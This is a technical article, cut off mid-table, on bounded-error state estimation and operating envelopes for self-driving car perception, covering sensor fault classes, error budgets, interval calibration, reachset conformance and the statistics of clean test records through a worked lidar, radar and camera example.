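# Verifiable operating envelopes for self-driving perception when sensors fail

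## What an operating envelope claims, and how sensors fail

A self-driving car acts on the output of its perception system, the sensors and software that work out where the car is, how it is moving and what is around it. An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions (weather, speed, place, working sensors) under which a safety claim about perception holds. A simple example is "Perception is reliable in clear weather below 60 km/h with all sensors working." This is vague, and a verifiable envelope needs to replace "reliable" with a statement that other people can check.

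Control theory offers one way to do that. Many times a second, the car's software computes a set of states that must contain the true one as long as each sensor's error stays within a stated bound. A state is a short list of numbers, such as the car's position, its speed and the distance to the obstacle ahead. The planner treats every state in the set as possible and brakes early enough for the worst of them. The guarantee no longer holds if a sensor's error exceeds its bound, which can happen when a lens ices over, a bracket bends or a clock slips.

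### What perception has to deliver

A planner needs to know the car's position and motion, and what obstacles are around it. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) assigns position and motion to a localization layer and obstacles to a perception layer, which outputs detected objects, their tracks, lane markings and free space. The survey stresses that sensors measure very little of this directly. Software infers most of it from light, echoes and timings, and each kind of measurement can go wrong in its own way.

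A camera records the light that falls on each pixel, which makes it well suited to recognising objects. A single camera can't measure distance or speed directly, so software has to infer depth from cues such as an object's apparent size, or from a second camera in a stereo pair. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. If the round trip takes τ seconds, the range is cτ/2, where c is the speed of light. Radar measures range in a similar way using radio waves. It also measures speed towards or away from the car directly from the Doppler shift, and it works far better in fog. However, its angular resolution is coarse, and echoes that bounce off other surfaces can produce false targets.

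Iqbal and colleagues report that an ordinary satellite receiver locates a car to within 2 to 5 m under open sky, and correction services can reduce the error to centimetres. Between tall buildings, the signal may reflect off a facade, which adds metres or tens of metres to the measured distance to the satellite, and the receiver's usual quality checks still pass. Inertial sensors fill the gaps by measuring acceleration and rotation 100 to 1,000 times a second. They need no outside signal, but their errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads a constant 0.05 m/s² too high, the estimated position will be off by 2.5 m after ten seconds without correction and by 10 m after twenty. Wheel sensors help at low speed unless a wheel slips.

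We will use one example from here on. A car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its speed measurement is accurate to within 0.2 m/s. Three sensors measure the gap: a lidar to within 0.2 m, a radar to within 0.5 m and a stereo camera to within 1.5 m. Suppose the true gap at some instant is 40 m, and the sensors read as follows.

| Sensor | Error bound | Reading | Gaps the reading allows |
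|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.2 m | 40.1 m | 39.9 to 40.3 m |
| Radar | 0.5 m | 39.7 m | 39.2 to 40.2 m |
| Stereo camera | 1.5 m | 40.9 m | 39.4 to 42.4 m |

If all three bounds hold, the true gap lies in all three intervals, and so between 39.9 and 40.2 m. The radar, though less accurate than the lidar, narrows the lidar's interval slightly, and the camera does not narrow it further here.

### Domain, envelope and enclosure

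Carmakers call the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to function its operational design domain (ODD), and several industry standards build on this concept. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats the ODD as a subset of the operational domain, which is the surroundings the vehicle could meet. A list of statements about attributes such as road type, rain and light defines that subset.

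Such a list is never complete, so it matters how one treats the conditions it leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, an industry format for writing ODDs. In the restrictive mode, anything the list omits is excluded, and in the permissive mode, anything it omits is included. If nobody thought to mention smoke, a restrictive ODD forbids driving through it and a permissive one allows it. Only the restrictive mode suits a safety claim, though it also rules out a lot of harmless driving.

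An operating envelope, as used here, is narrower than an ODD and more directly useful in a proof. It applies to one claim about perception and includes the condition of the sensors. For the example car, it might require dry air, a closing speed of at most 15.2 m/s, and lidar, radar and camera each within its bound. On a clear morning with a loose lidar bracket, the car is inside its ODD as far as weather and road go, but outside this envelope. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) makes the related point that the limits engineers write for the whole system, in terms of position, speed or weather, do not always match the limits of the data that a learned component can handle. For example, rain may be well under the permitted rate while low sun on the wet road produces images unlike any in the training set.

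The enclosure is a set of states, whereas the ODD and the envelope are sets of conditions. The software computes a new enclosure at every step. In the example, it is the interval from 39.9 to 40.2 m. The envelope is the reason to believe that the true gap lies in that interval. When the envelope no longer holds, the computer will usually keep producing intervals, and they may look normal.

### The form every guarantee takes

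In 2021 Althoff and Rath, in *Comparison of Guaranteed State Estimators for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, gave a definition that covers most of the methods for computing such sets. The state x changes from one step to the next by a known rule plus a disturbance w, and a sensor delivers a reading y that equals some function of the state plus an error v:

xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ₋₁ + wₖ₋₁  and  yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ

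A, B and C are fixed matrices, and u is the known input, such as a steering or braking command. The disturbance w and the measurement error v are unknown, but w lies in a stated set W and v in a stated set V. The set of possible states Sₖ then contains every xₖ that the rule can reach from some state in Sₖ₋₁ with some disturbance in W, and that is consistent with the new reading for some error in V. For the example car, the rule is that the new gap equals the old gap minus the distance travelled. W covers the 0.2 m/s uncertainty in speed, and V for the lidar is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 m.

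The true state stays in Sₖ at every step for as long as the assumptions hold. It starts in S₀ by assumption. If it is in the set at one step and the real disturbance lies in W, the predicted set includes the next state. If the real sensor error lies in V, comparing the prediction with the sensor reading cannot rule that state out, so it is in the next set too. Practical methods save time by computing a set slightly larger than Sₖ, which still contains the true state.

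That definition assumes every sensor is within its bound. A real car has to allow for some that are not, which requires a fourth assumption, the fault limit. This is the largest number of sensors assumed to be wrong at the same time. The guarantees in this field have the following form, with variations.

The computed set contains the true state if four conditions hold: the starting set contains the true state at the start, the motion model with its stated disturbances covers how things really move, each working sensor's error stays within its bound, and no more sensors are wrong at once than the fault limit allows.

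An operating envelope's guarantee is conditional. If its premises hold, the computed set contains the car's true state. Anything that goes wrong on the road does so by breaking one of those premises. The theorem is then still true but no longer applies to this car, though the set may still contain the true state by luck. Because each set is built from the previous one, a single bad reading that makes a set exclude the true state also gives the next step a wrong starting point, so the error can persist after the readings return to normal.

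Most driving software instead reports a best estimate with a covariance. The covariance describes the expected spread of the error around the estimate, usually on the assumption that errors are random, average to zero and follow a bell curve. If the lidar's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, about one reading in twenty is off by more than 0.2 m. At ten readings a second, that is one every two seconds, which the method allows for. Averaging a hundred independent readings of a fixed distance cuts the standard deviation to 0.01 m.

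If that lidar also has a constant error of 0.15 m, averaging does not reduce it. The estimate settles 15 cm from the truth while the covariance still implies a standard deviation of 1 cm, so the truth is fifteen standard deviations away. A filter can estimate a bias as an extra unknown, but only if its designer included it and the other measurements reveal it. An error bound covers this case if it is wide enough for the bias and the noise together, because it makes no assumption about how errors behave within it. They may be constant, correlated or even malicious. The book chapter *Static Set-membership State Estimation* adds that the containment still holds when the equations are nonlinear, as they are when a robot locates itself from distances to beacons.

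The bound has to cover the worst error, so the set is often wide. The set also doesn't show where inside it the truth is likely to be, and one error a centimetre too large voids the guarantee. It therefore matters where a bound like 0.2 m comes from and who vouches for it, which is the next question to take up. Iqbal and colleagues show why a bound is still worth pursuing by tracing a failure through a typical system. A camera and a lidar have slipped out of alignment by one degree, and the software pairs a pedestrian in the image with the wrong laser points. The tracker, predictor and planner then all work as designed, but the tracker reports a tight covariance, the predictor passes on a narrow forecast, and the planner accepts a gap in traffic that it should have refused.

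The idea of computing a set of possible states dates from the late 1960s. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, assumed that observation errors were unknown except for bounds on their size or energy, and made the estimate a set instead of a single point. His motive was to track an evasive target, whose pilot does not steer at random but can only turn the aircraft so hard. The same year, Witsenhausen (1968), in *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations*, defined the set of all states compatible with the observed outputs. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) then showed that if the disturbances and errors share a single energy budget, this set is exactly an ellipsoid, and its centre obeys the same equations as the Kalman filter, the standard method for estimates with covariances. If the limits apply separately at each instant, which they considered the more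 important case in practice, the set is not an ellipsoid and can only be enclosed in one.

### Sorting failures by what they do to the guarantee

Lists of sensor faults usually group them by cause. *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) has seven classes: a defective part, damage to the cover, a layer of dirt or ice, a mounting problem, an attack, bad environmental conditions, and crosstalk from other sensors. This grouping is useful for cleaning and repair. For a guarantee, a fault's effect matters more than its cause, because the same film of mud can hide a real object or create a false one, and these errors affect the computed set differently. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes failures from limitations.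 An ultrasonic parking sensor that misses an object 100 m away has not failed, because its specified range is only 2 m, but the envelope has to state this limitation.

**Lost data** is the mildest case. Suppose all three gap sensors of the example car send no data for one second while the car holds its speed. The car covers between 14.8 and 15.2 m, so the interval for the gap changes from 39.9 to 40.2 m to 24.7 to 25.4 m. The new interval is more than twice as wide, but it still contains the true gap. If the software detects the loss, the guarantee holds for as long as the loss lasts, though it becomes less useful as the interval widens.

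**Frozen data** occurs when a sensor, or the computer behind it, repeats an old reading as if it were new. After a tenth of a second the true gap is 38.5 m, so a lidar stuck at 40.1 m is wrong by 1.6 m, eight times its 0.2 m bound. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of camera, lidar and radar faults, lists several causes of this kind of fault, including processing delays that leave a radar with an outdated list of targets, and software that loses frames or puts them in the wrong order. When the car is stopped behind another at a red light, a frozen sensor can give the same reading as a working one.

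**Outliers** are single readings with very large errors, such as a radar ghost or a lidar return from a droplet on the window. They exceed the bound briefly but by a lot, so they tend to be inconsistent with the other sensors' readings and the car's own motion.

**Constant bias** does no harm until it exceeds the margin the bound allows for it. **Drift**, a bias that grows or a mount that shifts, may exceed that margin without any distinct event. With the readings in the table, a lidar drift of 0.4 m gives a reading of 40.5 m, which allows gaps from 40.3 to 40.7 m. The radar allows nothing above 40.2 m, so the contradiction reveals the fault. A drift of only 0.25 m gives a reading of 40.35 m, which allows 40.15 to 40.55 m. That still overlaps with the other two intervals, so the fault goes undetected. The computed interval, 40.15 to 40.20 m, looks very precise because it is the narrowest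 so far, but it excludes the true gap of 40 m.

An error of 15 cm will rarely matter in front of a stopped car. Misalignment is more serious because the error grows with distance. Iqbal and colleagues calculate that a one-degree misalignment between camera and lidar shifts an object sideways by 1.75 m at a range of 100 m. Heat alone can change a sensor's calibration, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. Yet of the 95 publications on lidar faults that Goelles and colleagues had collected by the end of 2019, 46 mentioned bad environmental conditions and only two dealt with mounting.

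**Reduced range**, from fog, rain or dirt, affects a different part of the claim. The light that comes back through fog falls off exponentially with distance, so if a tenth of it survives the trip to an object at 50 m, a hundredth survives the trip to 100 m. Iqbal and colleagues report that in heavy rain and dense fog a lidar's chance of detecting distant objects drops well below one half. The returns that do arrive may still be accurate to 0.2 m, but it is no longer safe to infer "nothing there" from "no return", and a bound on measurement error does not cover that inference.

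**Timing errors** cause position errors in proportion to speed. At 15 m/s, a timestamp that is off by 10 ms shifts the measured gap by 0.15 m, which uses up three quarters of the lidar's error allowance even if the lidar itself makes no error. A 20 ms timing error shifts the gap by 0.30 m, which exceeds the allowance.

**Deliberate falsification** can be crude or subtle, and Matos and colleagues describe both for satellite positioning. Jamming, the crude form, blocks the signal and so amounts to lost data. Spoofing, the subtle form, replaces the signal with a false one that leads the car off course. Bounded-error methods have one advantage here because they don't assume that errors are random. But an attacker who knows the bounds can choose an error, like the 0.25 m drift above, just small enough for the false reading to overlap with those of the unaffected sensors.

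**Common-cause failure** can push the number of failed sensors past the fault limit. Designers often argue that three sensors will not all fail together, but this assumes that they fail independently. Two lidars see no better through fog than one, so Iqbal and colleagues recommend mixing kinds of sensor. Even a mixture has limits. If the example car has a fault limit of one, its software may overrule a single dissenting sensor. When fog corrupts the lidar and camera together and their wrong readings happen to agree, the software may therefore overrule the radar, even though the radar is correct.

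### A car outside its envelope, or an envelope that was wrong

All of this suggests a watchdog, software that checks whether the premises still hold and stops the car when they do not. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), an IEEE working group's expert consensus on missing research, contains no experiments but explains why this is difficult. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes no longer slow it as they should, but it cannot by itself decide whether the car should then brake earlier, keep to easier roads or stop altogether. The paper also finds less work on how a system should behave once it can no longer achieve the desired behaviour. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) gives the general rule that a fallback must start when the system can no longer meet the requirements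 that follow from its ODD, but this rule does not specify which fallback is safe.

Leahy and colleagues want methods that can distinguish a system outside its operating envelope from one whose model misrepresents that envelope. In their view, existing monitors and tests for unfamiliar data were not built to check whether a model still matches the car or its surroundings.

In the example, lidar and radar disagree about the gap. A stone may have knocked the lidar's bracket, in which case the envelope was sound but this car has left it, and the remedy is to stop using the lidar and slow down. Or the lidar may be undamaged, and 0.2 m was never a true bound for, say, wet black paint. Every car of the same model then has the same false bound in its software, and many of them will have encountered wet black paint without their sensors disagreeing. Turning off the lidar on this car does not correct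 the bound in the others. When the disagreement occurs, the car may be unable to tell which case it is in.

The US federal road safety regulator is investigating a similar case. Its report, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone and leaves a human driver responsible. The system included software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. The report lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. These conditions exceeded what the cameras could handle, and the detection software misjudged that limit. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update to the software might have made a difference in three of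 the nine crashes. The regulator has not reached a final finding, and its letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), asks Tesla for more data.

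## Setting error bounds for each sensor

The example car's guarantee depends on its lidar never being wrong by more than 0.2 m. To justify that number, an engineer usually starts by listing everything that can make a reading wrong, then sets a limit on the error from each source and adds up the limits.

### Adding up the terms

The lidar's error bound covers noise, resolution, bias, temperature, mounting angle and timestamp offset. Resolution is the smallest step in which the device reports distance, and rounding to the nearest step adds an error of up to half a step. Temperature matters because the bias changes as the electronics warm up.

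Suppose the lidar's noise never exceeds 0.015 m. The device reports distance in steps of 0.01 m, so rounding adds at most 0.005 m, and bias and temperature each add at most another 0.005 m. These four errors total 0.03 m, the figure on the data sheet. The car's computer may timestamp a reading up to 10 ms early or late, which at 15 m/s adds the 0.15 m mentioned earlier. The total is 0.18 m, which the engineer rounds up to 0.2 m.

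Naeimaei and Schön (2025), in *Interval-based Uncertainty Bounding for Terrestrial Laser Scanning Observations*, apply the general form of this sum to a surveying instrument. If a measurement f depends on quantities s₁, s₂ and so on, and each is off by at most Δs₁, Δs₂ and so on, then for small errors f is off by at most

Δf = |∂f/∂s₁| Δs₁ + |∂f/∂s₂| Δs₂ + …

Each derivative is the sensitivity of the measurement to one quantity. For the timestamp, it is the speed. A worst-case bound has to add the errors in full, because a bias and a clock offset can shift every reading in the same direction for months. The usual rule for random errors suits independent errors, which partly cancel. It takes the square root of the sum of the squares, which here would give √(0.03² + 0.15²), or 0.153 m.

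At a closing speed of v metres per second, the lidar's bound is 0.03 + 0.01v metres. At 30 m/s this is 0.33 m, which exceeds the 0.2 m bound even though the lidar is working perfectly. The lidar's bound reaches 0.2 m at 17 m/s (about 61 km/h), so an envelope that includes the 0.2 m bound must also state a maximum closing speed of 17 m/s or less. An oncoming car at 15 m/s has the same effect as doubling the example car's own speed.

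An error of 0.2 degrees in the mounting angle barely affects the gap, but it moves a point 50 m away sideways by 0.17 m. A timing error of 10 ms adds another 0.2 degrees when the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, as it might at a junction.

| Source of error | Largest effect in the example | Condition the envelope must state |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, rounding and bias | 0.025 m in distance | Surfaces and distances for which the limits hold |
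| Temperature | 0.005 m in distance | Temperature range |
| Timestamp offset of 10 ms | 0.15 m in distance at 15 m/s | Maximum closing speed |
| Mounting error of 0.2 degrees | 0.17 m sideways at 50 m | Maximum distance |

The stereo camera's bound depends on distance even more strongly. Stereo software computes depth from the shift of an object between the left and right images, and the shift shrinks as the object gets farther away. With cameras 0.54 m apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, an object at 40 m shifts by 9.45 pixels. An error of a third of a pixel in that shift puts the depth off by just under 1.5 m. At 80 m, the same error puts it off by about 6 m. A fixed bound of 1.5 m therefore holds only up to about 40 m, and covering longer distances requires a formula that widens the bound with distance.

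### Data sheets and calibration runs

All of this assumes that 0.03 m is the lidar's largest error. The meaning of such a figure varies between data sheets. *Efficient Algorithms for Synchronizing Localization Sensors under Interval Uncertainty* (Voges, Wagner and Kreinovich, 2017) treats the manufacturer's figure as a guaranteed upper limit. *Localization in Urban Environments* (Ehambram, 2023), a dissertation on locating cars between buildings, likewise widens each lidar distance and angle by the maximum error that the manufacturer specifies. But Naeimaei and Schön use the data-sheet figure for the surveying scanner they studied, 1.2 mm plus 0.01 mm per metre of distance, as a standard deviation.

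In the calibration experiments of *LV-Calib* (2026), most but not all of the selected lidar points fell within one standard deviation in range. If the example lidar's 0.03 m is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the readings exceed it. Allowing three standard deviations brings the sum to 0.24 m, which is over the 0.2 m bound, and about one reading in 370 would still exceed the allowance.

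Even a true maximum applies only to what the manufacturer tested. Naeimaei and Schön point out that no general rule describes how laser light interacts with different surfaces, that instruments often process their measurements in undisclosed ways, and that manufacturers may leave out relevant information. Ehambram's model also ignores the width of the laser beam, treating its effect as minor. The effect probably is minor on a flat wall, but at the edge of a parked car, the spot can fall partly on the car and partly on whatever is behind it.

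Error bounds can come from calibrating the actual device instead of from its data sheet. Naeimaei and Schön used four repeated calibrations of one scanner to set limits for ten alignment parameters. Each limit was the difference between the parameter's highest and lowest values. With these limits, misalignment accounted for up to 0.2 mm of error in distance. The air accounted for up to 1.2 mm during measurements at a dam, where the temperature varied by 14.9 °C. These errors are tiny by a car's standards, and the scanner is far more precise than the sensors a car carries.

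They then confirmed that the corrections from all four calibrations stay within the resulting bound around the average. That check could not have failed, because no value can be farther from its group's average than the group's whole spread. Only a fifth calibration would test the bound. If all five differ only by chance, the fifth value of a given parameter has a two in five chance of being the highest or lowest so far. The bound extends somewhat beyond the range of the first four, so it would still contain some of those values.

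Engineers often multiply the largest error measured in calibration by a safety factor, to cover conditions that the calibration runs missed. If the largest lidar error in a week of runs is 0.12 m, a factor of 1.5 gives a bound of 0.18 m. But engineers can't tell from those runs how large the factor should be.

### Calibrating with intervals

Interval-based calibration produces a range for a clock offset or mounting angle, instead of the single best value that ordinary calibration produces. The range must contain the true value as long as the calibration measurements stay within their own bounds.

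Voges and colleagues derived error bounds for the clocks of a camera and an inertial unit. When one clock shows t, the other shows t′ = at + b, where b is the offset and a, which is close to 1, allows for one clock running faster. The two sensors are bolted together, and someone rotates them in front of a chessboard pattern at about 90 degrees per second. Both sensors measure the angle of rotation to within about one degree. At that speed the rig turns one degree in about 11 ms, so each clock gives the time at which the rig passed a given angle to within roughly 11 ms.

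Both intervals describe the same moment, so they must overlap once a and b convert one clock's time into the other's. This rules out any values of a and b that leave the intervals apart. A few seconds of rotation provide hundreds of these conditions, which together can narrow the range of possible values much more than any single one. The method finds the smallest and largest possible a and b by comparing all pairs of intervals. For n intervals, this takes on the order of n² steps, compared with n³·⁵ for a general-purpose solver.

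The value of *a* matters as much as the offset. Two clocks whose rates differ by 50 parts per million drift apart by 3 ms a minute. Even if they start synchronised, after 200 seconds they are 10 ms apart, the example car's full allowance, unless they are resynchronised.

A camera's separate causes of error are harder to list, since they include lens distortion, the focal length and the software that finds the chessboard's corners. *RGB-Laser Odometry Under Interval Uncertainty for Guaranteed Localization* (Voges and Wagner, 2018) uses one bound for all of them, the maximum reprojection error. This is the largest distance, in pixels, between a point in the calibration images and where the calibrated camera model places it. In the paper's first results, on the public KITTI recordings of a car driving around a German city, every computed set of positions contained the true one. *Set-Membership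 Extrinsic Calibration of a 3D LiDAR and a Camera* (Voges and Wagner, 2020) extended the approach to the position and angle of the lidar relative to the camera.

*Interval-Based Visual-LiDAR Sensor Fusion* (2021), by the same two researchers, combines lidar distances with camera features and uses all the error bounds, including the mounting error, to compute intervals for the vehicle's position and orientation. On real data, these intervals enclosed the true values. In three out of ten cases, they also exposed faults in an established method that ignores the uncertainty of the combined data.

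Interval calibration derives one bound from another, so it needs an initial bound. The clock method depends on the one-degree figure for the angles, and the camera method assumes that the calibration images are at least as difficult as any the camera will capture on the road.

### Fitting the bounds to recorded behaviour

Engineers can also set the bounds from recordings of the whole system. They add uncertainty to a model and increase that uncertainty until the model's predictions cover everything the system did in the recordings. Matthias Althoff's group in Munich has developed this method, called reachset conformance, since 2012. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every time step, the set of outputs it predicts contains every output the real system can produce.

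*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The engineer first builds an ordinary model that predicts a single outcome, then adds unknown quantities where the model may be wrong, such as a disturbance to the motion and an error in each sensor. An optimiser then searches for the limits on these quantities that make the predicted sets of outcomes as small as possible while still containing every recorded measurement. For the example car, each recording could be one approach to a parked vehicle, and the result would be bounds on the lidar error and the speed disturbance.

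The method also gives a figure for future runs. If the optimiser fits p parameters to n recorded runs, then a new run stays inside the predicted sets with an average probability of at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

The simplest case has a single parameter, the largest error in n runs. If a new run differs from those n runs only by chance, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to contain the largest error, so the new run's error exceeds all the earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). With five parameters and 999 runs, the formula gives 99.5%.

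The runs must be exchangeable, which means shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. If every recorded approach took place on a dry road, the 99.5% does not apply in rain. Lützow and colleagues tested their method on a car's brake system, using eight braking runs at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces. A model fitted to six of the runs also covered the other two. But with six runs, the formula guarantees at most 86% coverage, even for a model with one parameter, and the brake model has several. They say a useful guarantee would take considerably more runs.

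Conformant models provably stay conformant when an engineer connects them in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A carmaker could fit one model to the lidar and another to the clock, then combine them, though the combined sets are usually wider than those of a model fitted to the whole system. If a bracket or the software changes, the old recordings may no longer be representative. The engineer can then widen the bounds by judgement, but no statistical guarantee applies until there are enough new recordings.

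Reachset conformance checks each time step separately, a limitation that matters for the sets described earlier. For this reason, *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks it as the weakest of three relations between a model and a real system. Suppose a model gives a sensor a constant but unknown bias of between −1 and 1 m. A recording with an error of 1 m at one step and −1 m at the next passes at both steps, yet no constant bias could have produced it. The step-by-step check is enough for proving that a planned manoeuvre stays out of a forbidden area, but set-based estimation needs a stronger relation because it follows one trajectory through all its steps.

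### What a clean test record shows

All these methods rely on tests at some stage, and tests can cover only some of the situations that will occur. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that engineers can check conformance for the recorded samples but cannot prove it in general. Statistical methods can quantify the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose the lidar's error stays within 0.2 m in 10,000 independent samples. If each sample has a probability p of exceeding this bound, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/10,000, so with 95% confidence the true violation rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because for any large n, the limit after n samples without a violation is close to 3/n.

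A lidar that takes ten samples a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a bound of 3 violations in 10,000 samples is compatible with about 11 violations an hour. The test's 10,000 samples take under 17 minutes to collect. To support a claim of at most one violation in 1,000 hours, the same rule requires 3,000 hours without any.

Successive frames are also far from independent, because they show nearly the same scene through the same film of dirt at the same temperature. If the conditions that cause an error typically last ten seconds, 10,000 frames amount to about 100 independent stretches, and the limit rises to 3% of stretches. That still allows about 11 bad stretches an hour, but each contains 100 frames, so the test is compatible with more than 1,000 bad frames an hour instead of 11.

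Some errors stay constant throughout a test. Ten thousand frames from one car provide only one sample of how well the factory mounts lidars. Even if that lidar is mounted correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of badly mounted lidars is 95%. The test data therefore has to come from many cars, including old ones if the bound is to cover ageing.

Testing also needs a reference more accurate than the bound. Ehambram found that the reference positions in the KITTI recordings are sometimes offset from the building map and in rare cases jump. If a reference may be wrong by 0.1 m, a measured difference of 0.15 m could mean a lidar error of 0.25 m, and the test could record a violation as a pass.

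### Do real errors have a limit?

Critics of bounded-error methods object that real errors have no hard limit. A reflection off a wet lorry can give a false distance of almost any size, and however long the test, the next hour may bring a larger error than any seen before. On this view, there is always some chance that an error will exceed 0.2 m, or any other bound.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, that real sensor noise is bounded and that the bell curve, with its infinite tails, is the approximation. This must be true in a weak sense, since a lidar that reports distances from 0 to 200 m can't be wrong by more than 200 m about an object in that range. But a planner needs a limit closer to 0.2 m, and the critics are right that nobody can derive such a tight limit from physics alone.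 The false distance from the wet lorry is also not noise in the ordinary sense.

One way to limit a sensor's error is to reject readings that cannot be valid. The gap to a stopped vehicle can't shrink by 10 m in a tenth of a second, so software can discard any reading that implies it did. Ehambram filters camera features in a similar way, dropping a landmark if any sighting of it is more than 3 pixels from its predicted position, or 4 pixels in the KITTI recordings. Ehambram chose both thresholds by experiment. On one drive through Hanover, the filter removed 10% of the landmarks, including those on a moving vehicle, and the remaining sightings were off by 0.06 pixels on average. That average is low partly because the filter had already removed the large errors. This kind of filter works well against large errors, but it can't catch a false reading that fits the prediction.

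Another option is to keep the tight bound and count every violation as a sensor fault, which the fault limit then has to cover. The last option is to attach a probability to the bound. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, recommend stating that, with confidence 1 − δ in the collected data, the guarantee holds in at least a share 1 − α of cases. The rule of three gives a guarantee of this form, with δ = 5% and α = 0.03% for the 10,000 clean samples.

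This version is the easiest to defend because it goes no further than the tests support. But it is much weaker than it looks, since the set contains the true state only if the bound holds at every step. Over N steps, the chance of at least one violation can be as high as Nα. For an hour of driving with α at 0.03%, Nα is about 11, which gives no assurance because no probability exceeds 1. Getting the chance of a violation below one in a thousand per hour requires an α of about 3 in 100 million, which again requires 3,000 clean hours.

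Other work sets probabilistic bounds. *Uncertainty Quantification of Tightly Integrated LiDAR/IMU Localization Algorithms* (2023) limits the probability that the position error exceeds a set threshold. In *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration*, Cocheteux, Moreau and Davoine (2025) use conformal prediction to put intervals around the estimated angles between a camera and a lidar. The method uses errors on held-out examples to set the intervals' widths, so that they contain the true angles with a stated probability. Naeimaei and Schön combine the two approaches, using intervals for lasting errors and a bell curve for noise. This division seems sensible for a car too, because any test contains plenty of noise, which is easy to describe statistically, but a test on one car may contain only one value of a clock offset or a mounting error.

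### The cost of a wide bound

An engineer who doubts the 0.2 m figure could use 0.5 m instead. In the example, this seems to make little difference. With the same readings, the interval for the gap grows from 39.9–40.2 m to 39.6–40.2 m, so the planner has to allow for the stopped vehicle being 0.3 m closer.

A wide bound is more likely to be true, but it makes a faulty sensor harder to notice, which is its larger drawback. With the earlier readings and a lidar bound of 0.2 m, the lidar and radar readings become inconsistent once the lidar drifts by more than 0.3 m. With a bound of 0.5 m, the lidar can drift by 0.6 m before that happens.

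Wide bounds on angles cause trouble sooner. Suppose a parked car stands 0.5 m outside the example car's lane, 50 m ahead. If the mounting error is at most 0.2 degrees, the parked car's position is uncertain by 0.17 m, so it is clearly outside the lane. If the bound is one degree, the uncertainty is 0.87 m, and the planner must allow for the parked car being in the lane. The example car would then brake for many vehicles that are not in its way. Ehambram likewise points out that overly pessimistic estimates make warnings so frequent that the system is of no practical use.

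Making a bound depend on the conditions is usually better than widening it everywhere. For example, the formula 0.03 + 0.01v, where v is speed in m/s, gives a bound of 0.08 m at 5 m/s and 0.33 m at 30 m/s. A fixed bound that is safe at 30 m/s would be about four times as wide as necessary in a car park.

### Writing the assumptions down

An error bound is only useful to other people if they can see the assumptions behind it. To examine how often researchers state such assumptions, Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control and verification of cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars and drones. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and sorted them by type. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. Over half of the labels they gave to assumptions concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing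 or perception.

The figure suggests that many published safety proofs assume accurate sensing. It does not show that carmakers neglect their sensors, because the survey covers research papers, which have page limits, and the researchers note that their broad modelling category may have absorbed some assumptions about sensing. One exception is a controller whose proof allows for missing measurements, provided that at most k are missing in any window of m measurements. Engineers can test this condition on a real car.

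Li and colleagues ask researchers to state limits on noise, lost data and delay, and to show how the result changes when those limits do. For the example lidar, raising the timing error from 10 ms to 15 ms lowers the speed at which the 0.2 m bound fails from 17 m/s to about 11 m/s (41 km/h), so the car is outside its envelope at the example speed of 54 km/h.

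## Computing a set that contains the true state

Once every sensor has an error bound, the car's computer can work out the set of states that are still possible. At every step, it predicts where each state in the previous set could have moved, then discards the predictions that the new readings rule out.

### One step for the example car

In the notation used earlier for the set Sₖ, the prediction is

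Sₚ = A Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ B uₖ₋₁ ⊕ W

The sign ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, which adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The matrix A moves each state in the old set, the known command shifts the result, and the disturbance set W widens it.

A reading yⱼ with an error of at most σⱼ then leaves only the states x for which

|Cⱼ x − yⱼ| ≤ σⱼ

Here Cⱼ x is the value the sensor would report for state x if it had no error. When the state has two components, these states lie between two parallel lines, so engineers call the region a strip. The new set Sₖ is the part of Sₚ that lies in every strip.

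Suppose the gap to the stopped vehicle is between 49.5 and 50.5 m, and the example car closes at 14.8 to 15.2 m/s. In 0.1 s it covers 1.48 to 1.52 m. The new gap is at least 49.5 − 1.52 = 47.98 m and at most 50.5 − 1.48 = 49.02 m. Three readings then arrive.

| Source | Reading and bound | Gaps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | – | 47.98 to 49.02 m |
| Lidar | 48.6 ± 0.2 m | 48.4 to 48.8 m |
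| Radar | 48.3 ± 0.5 m | 47.8 to 48.8 m |
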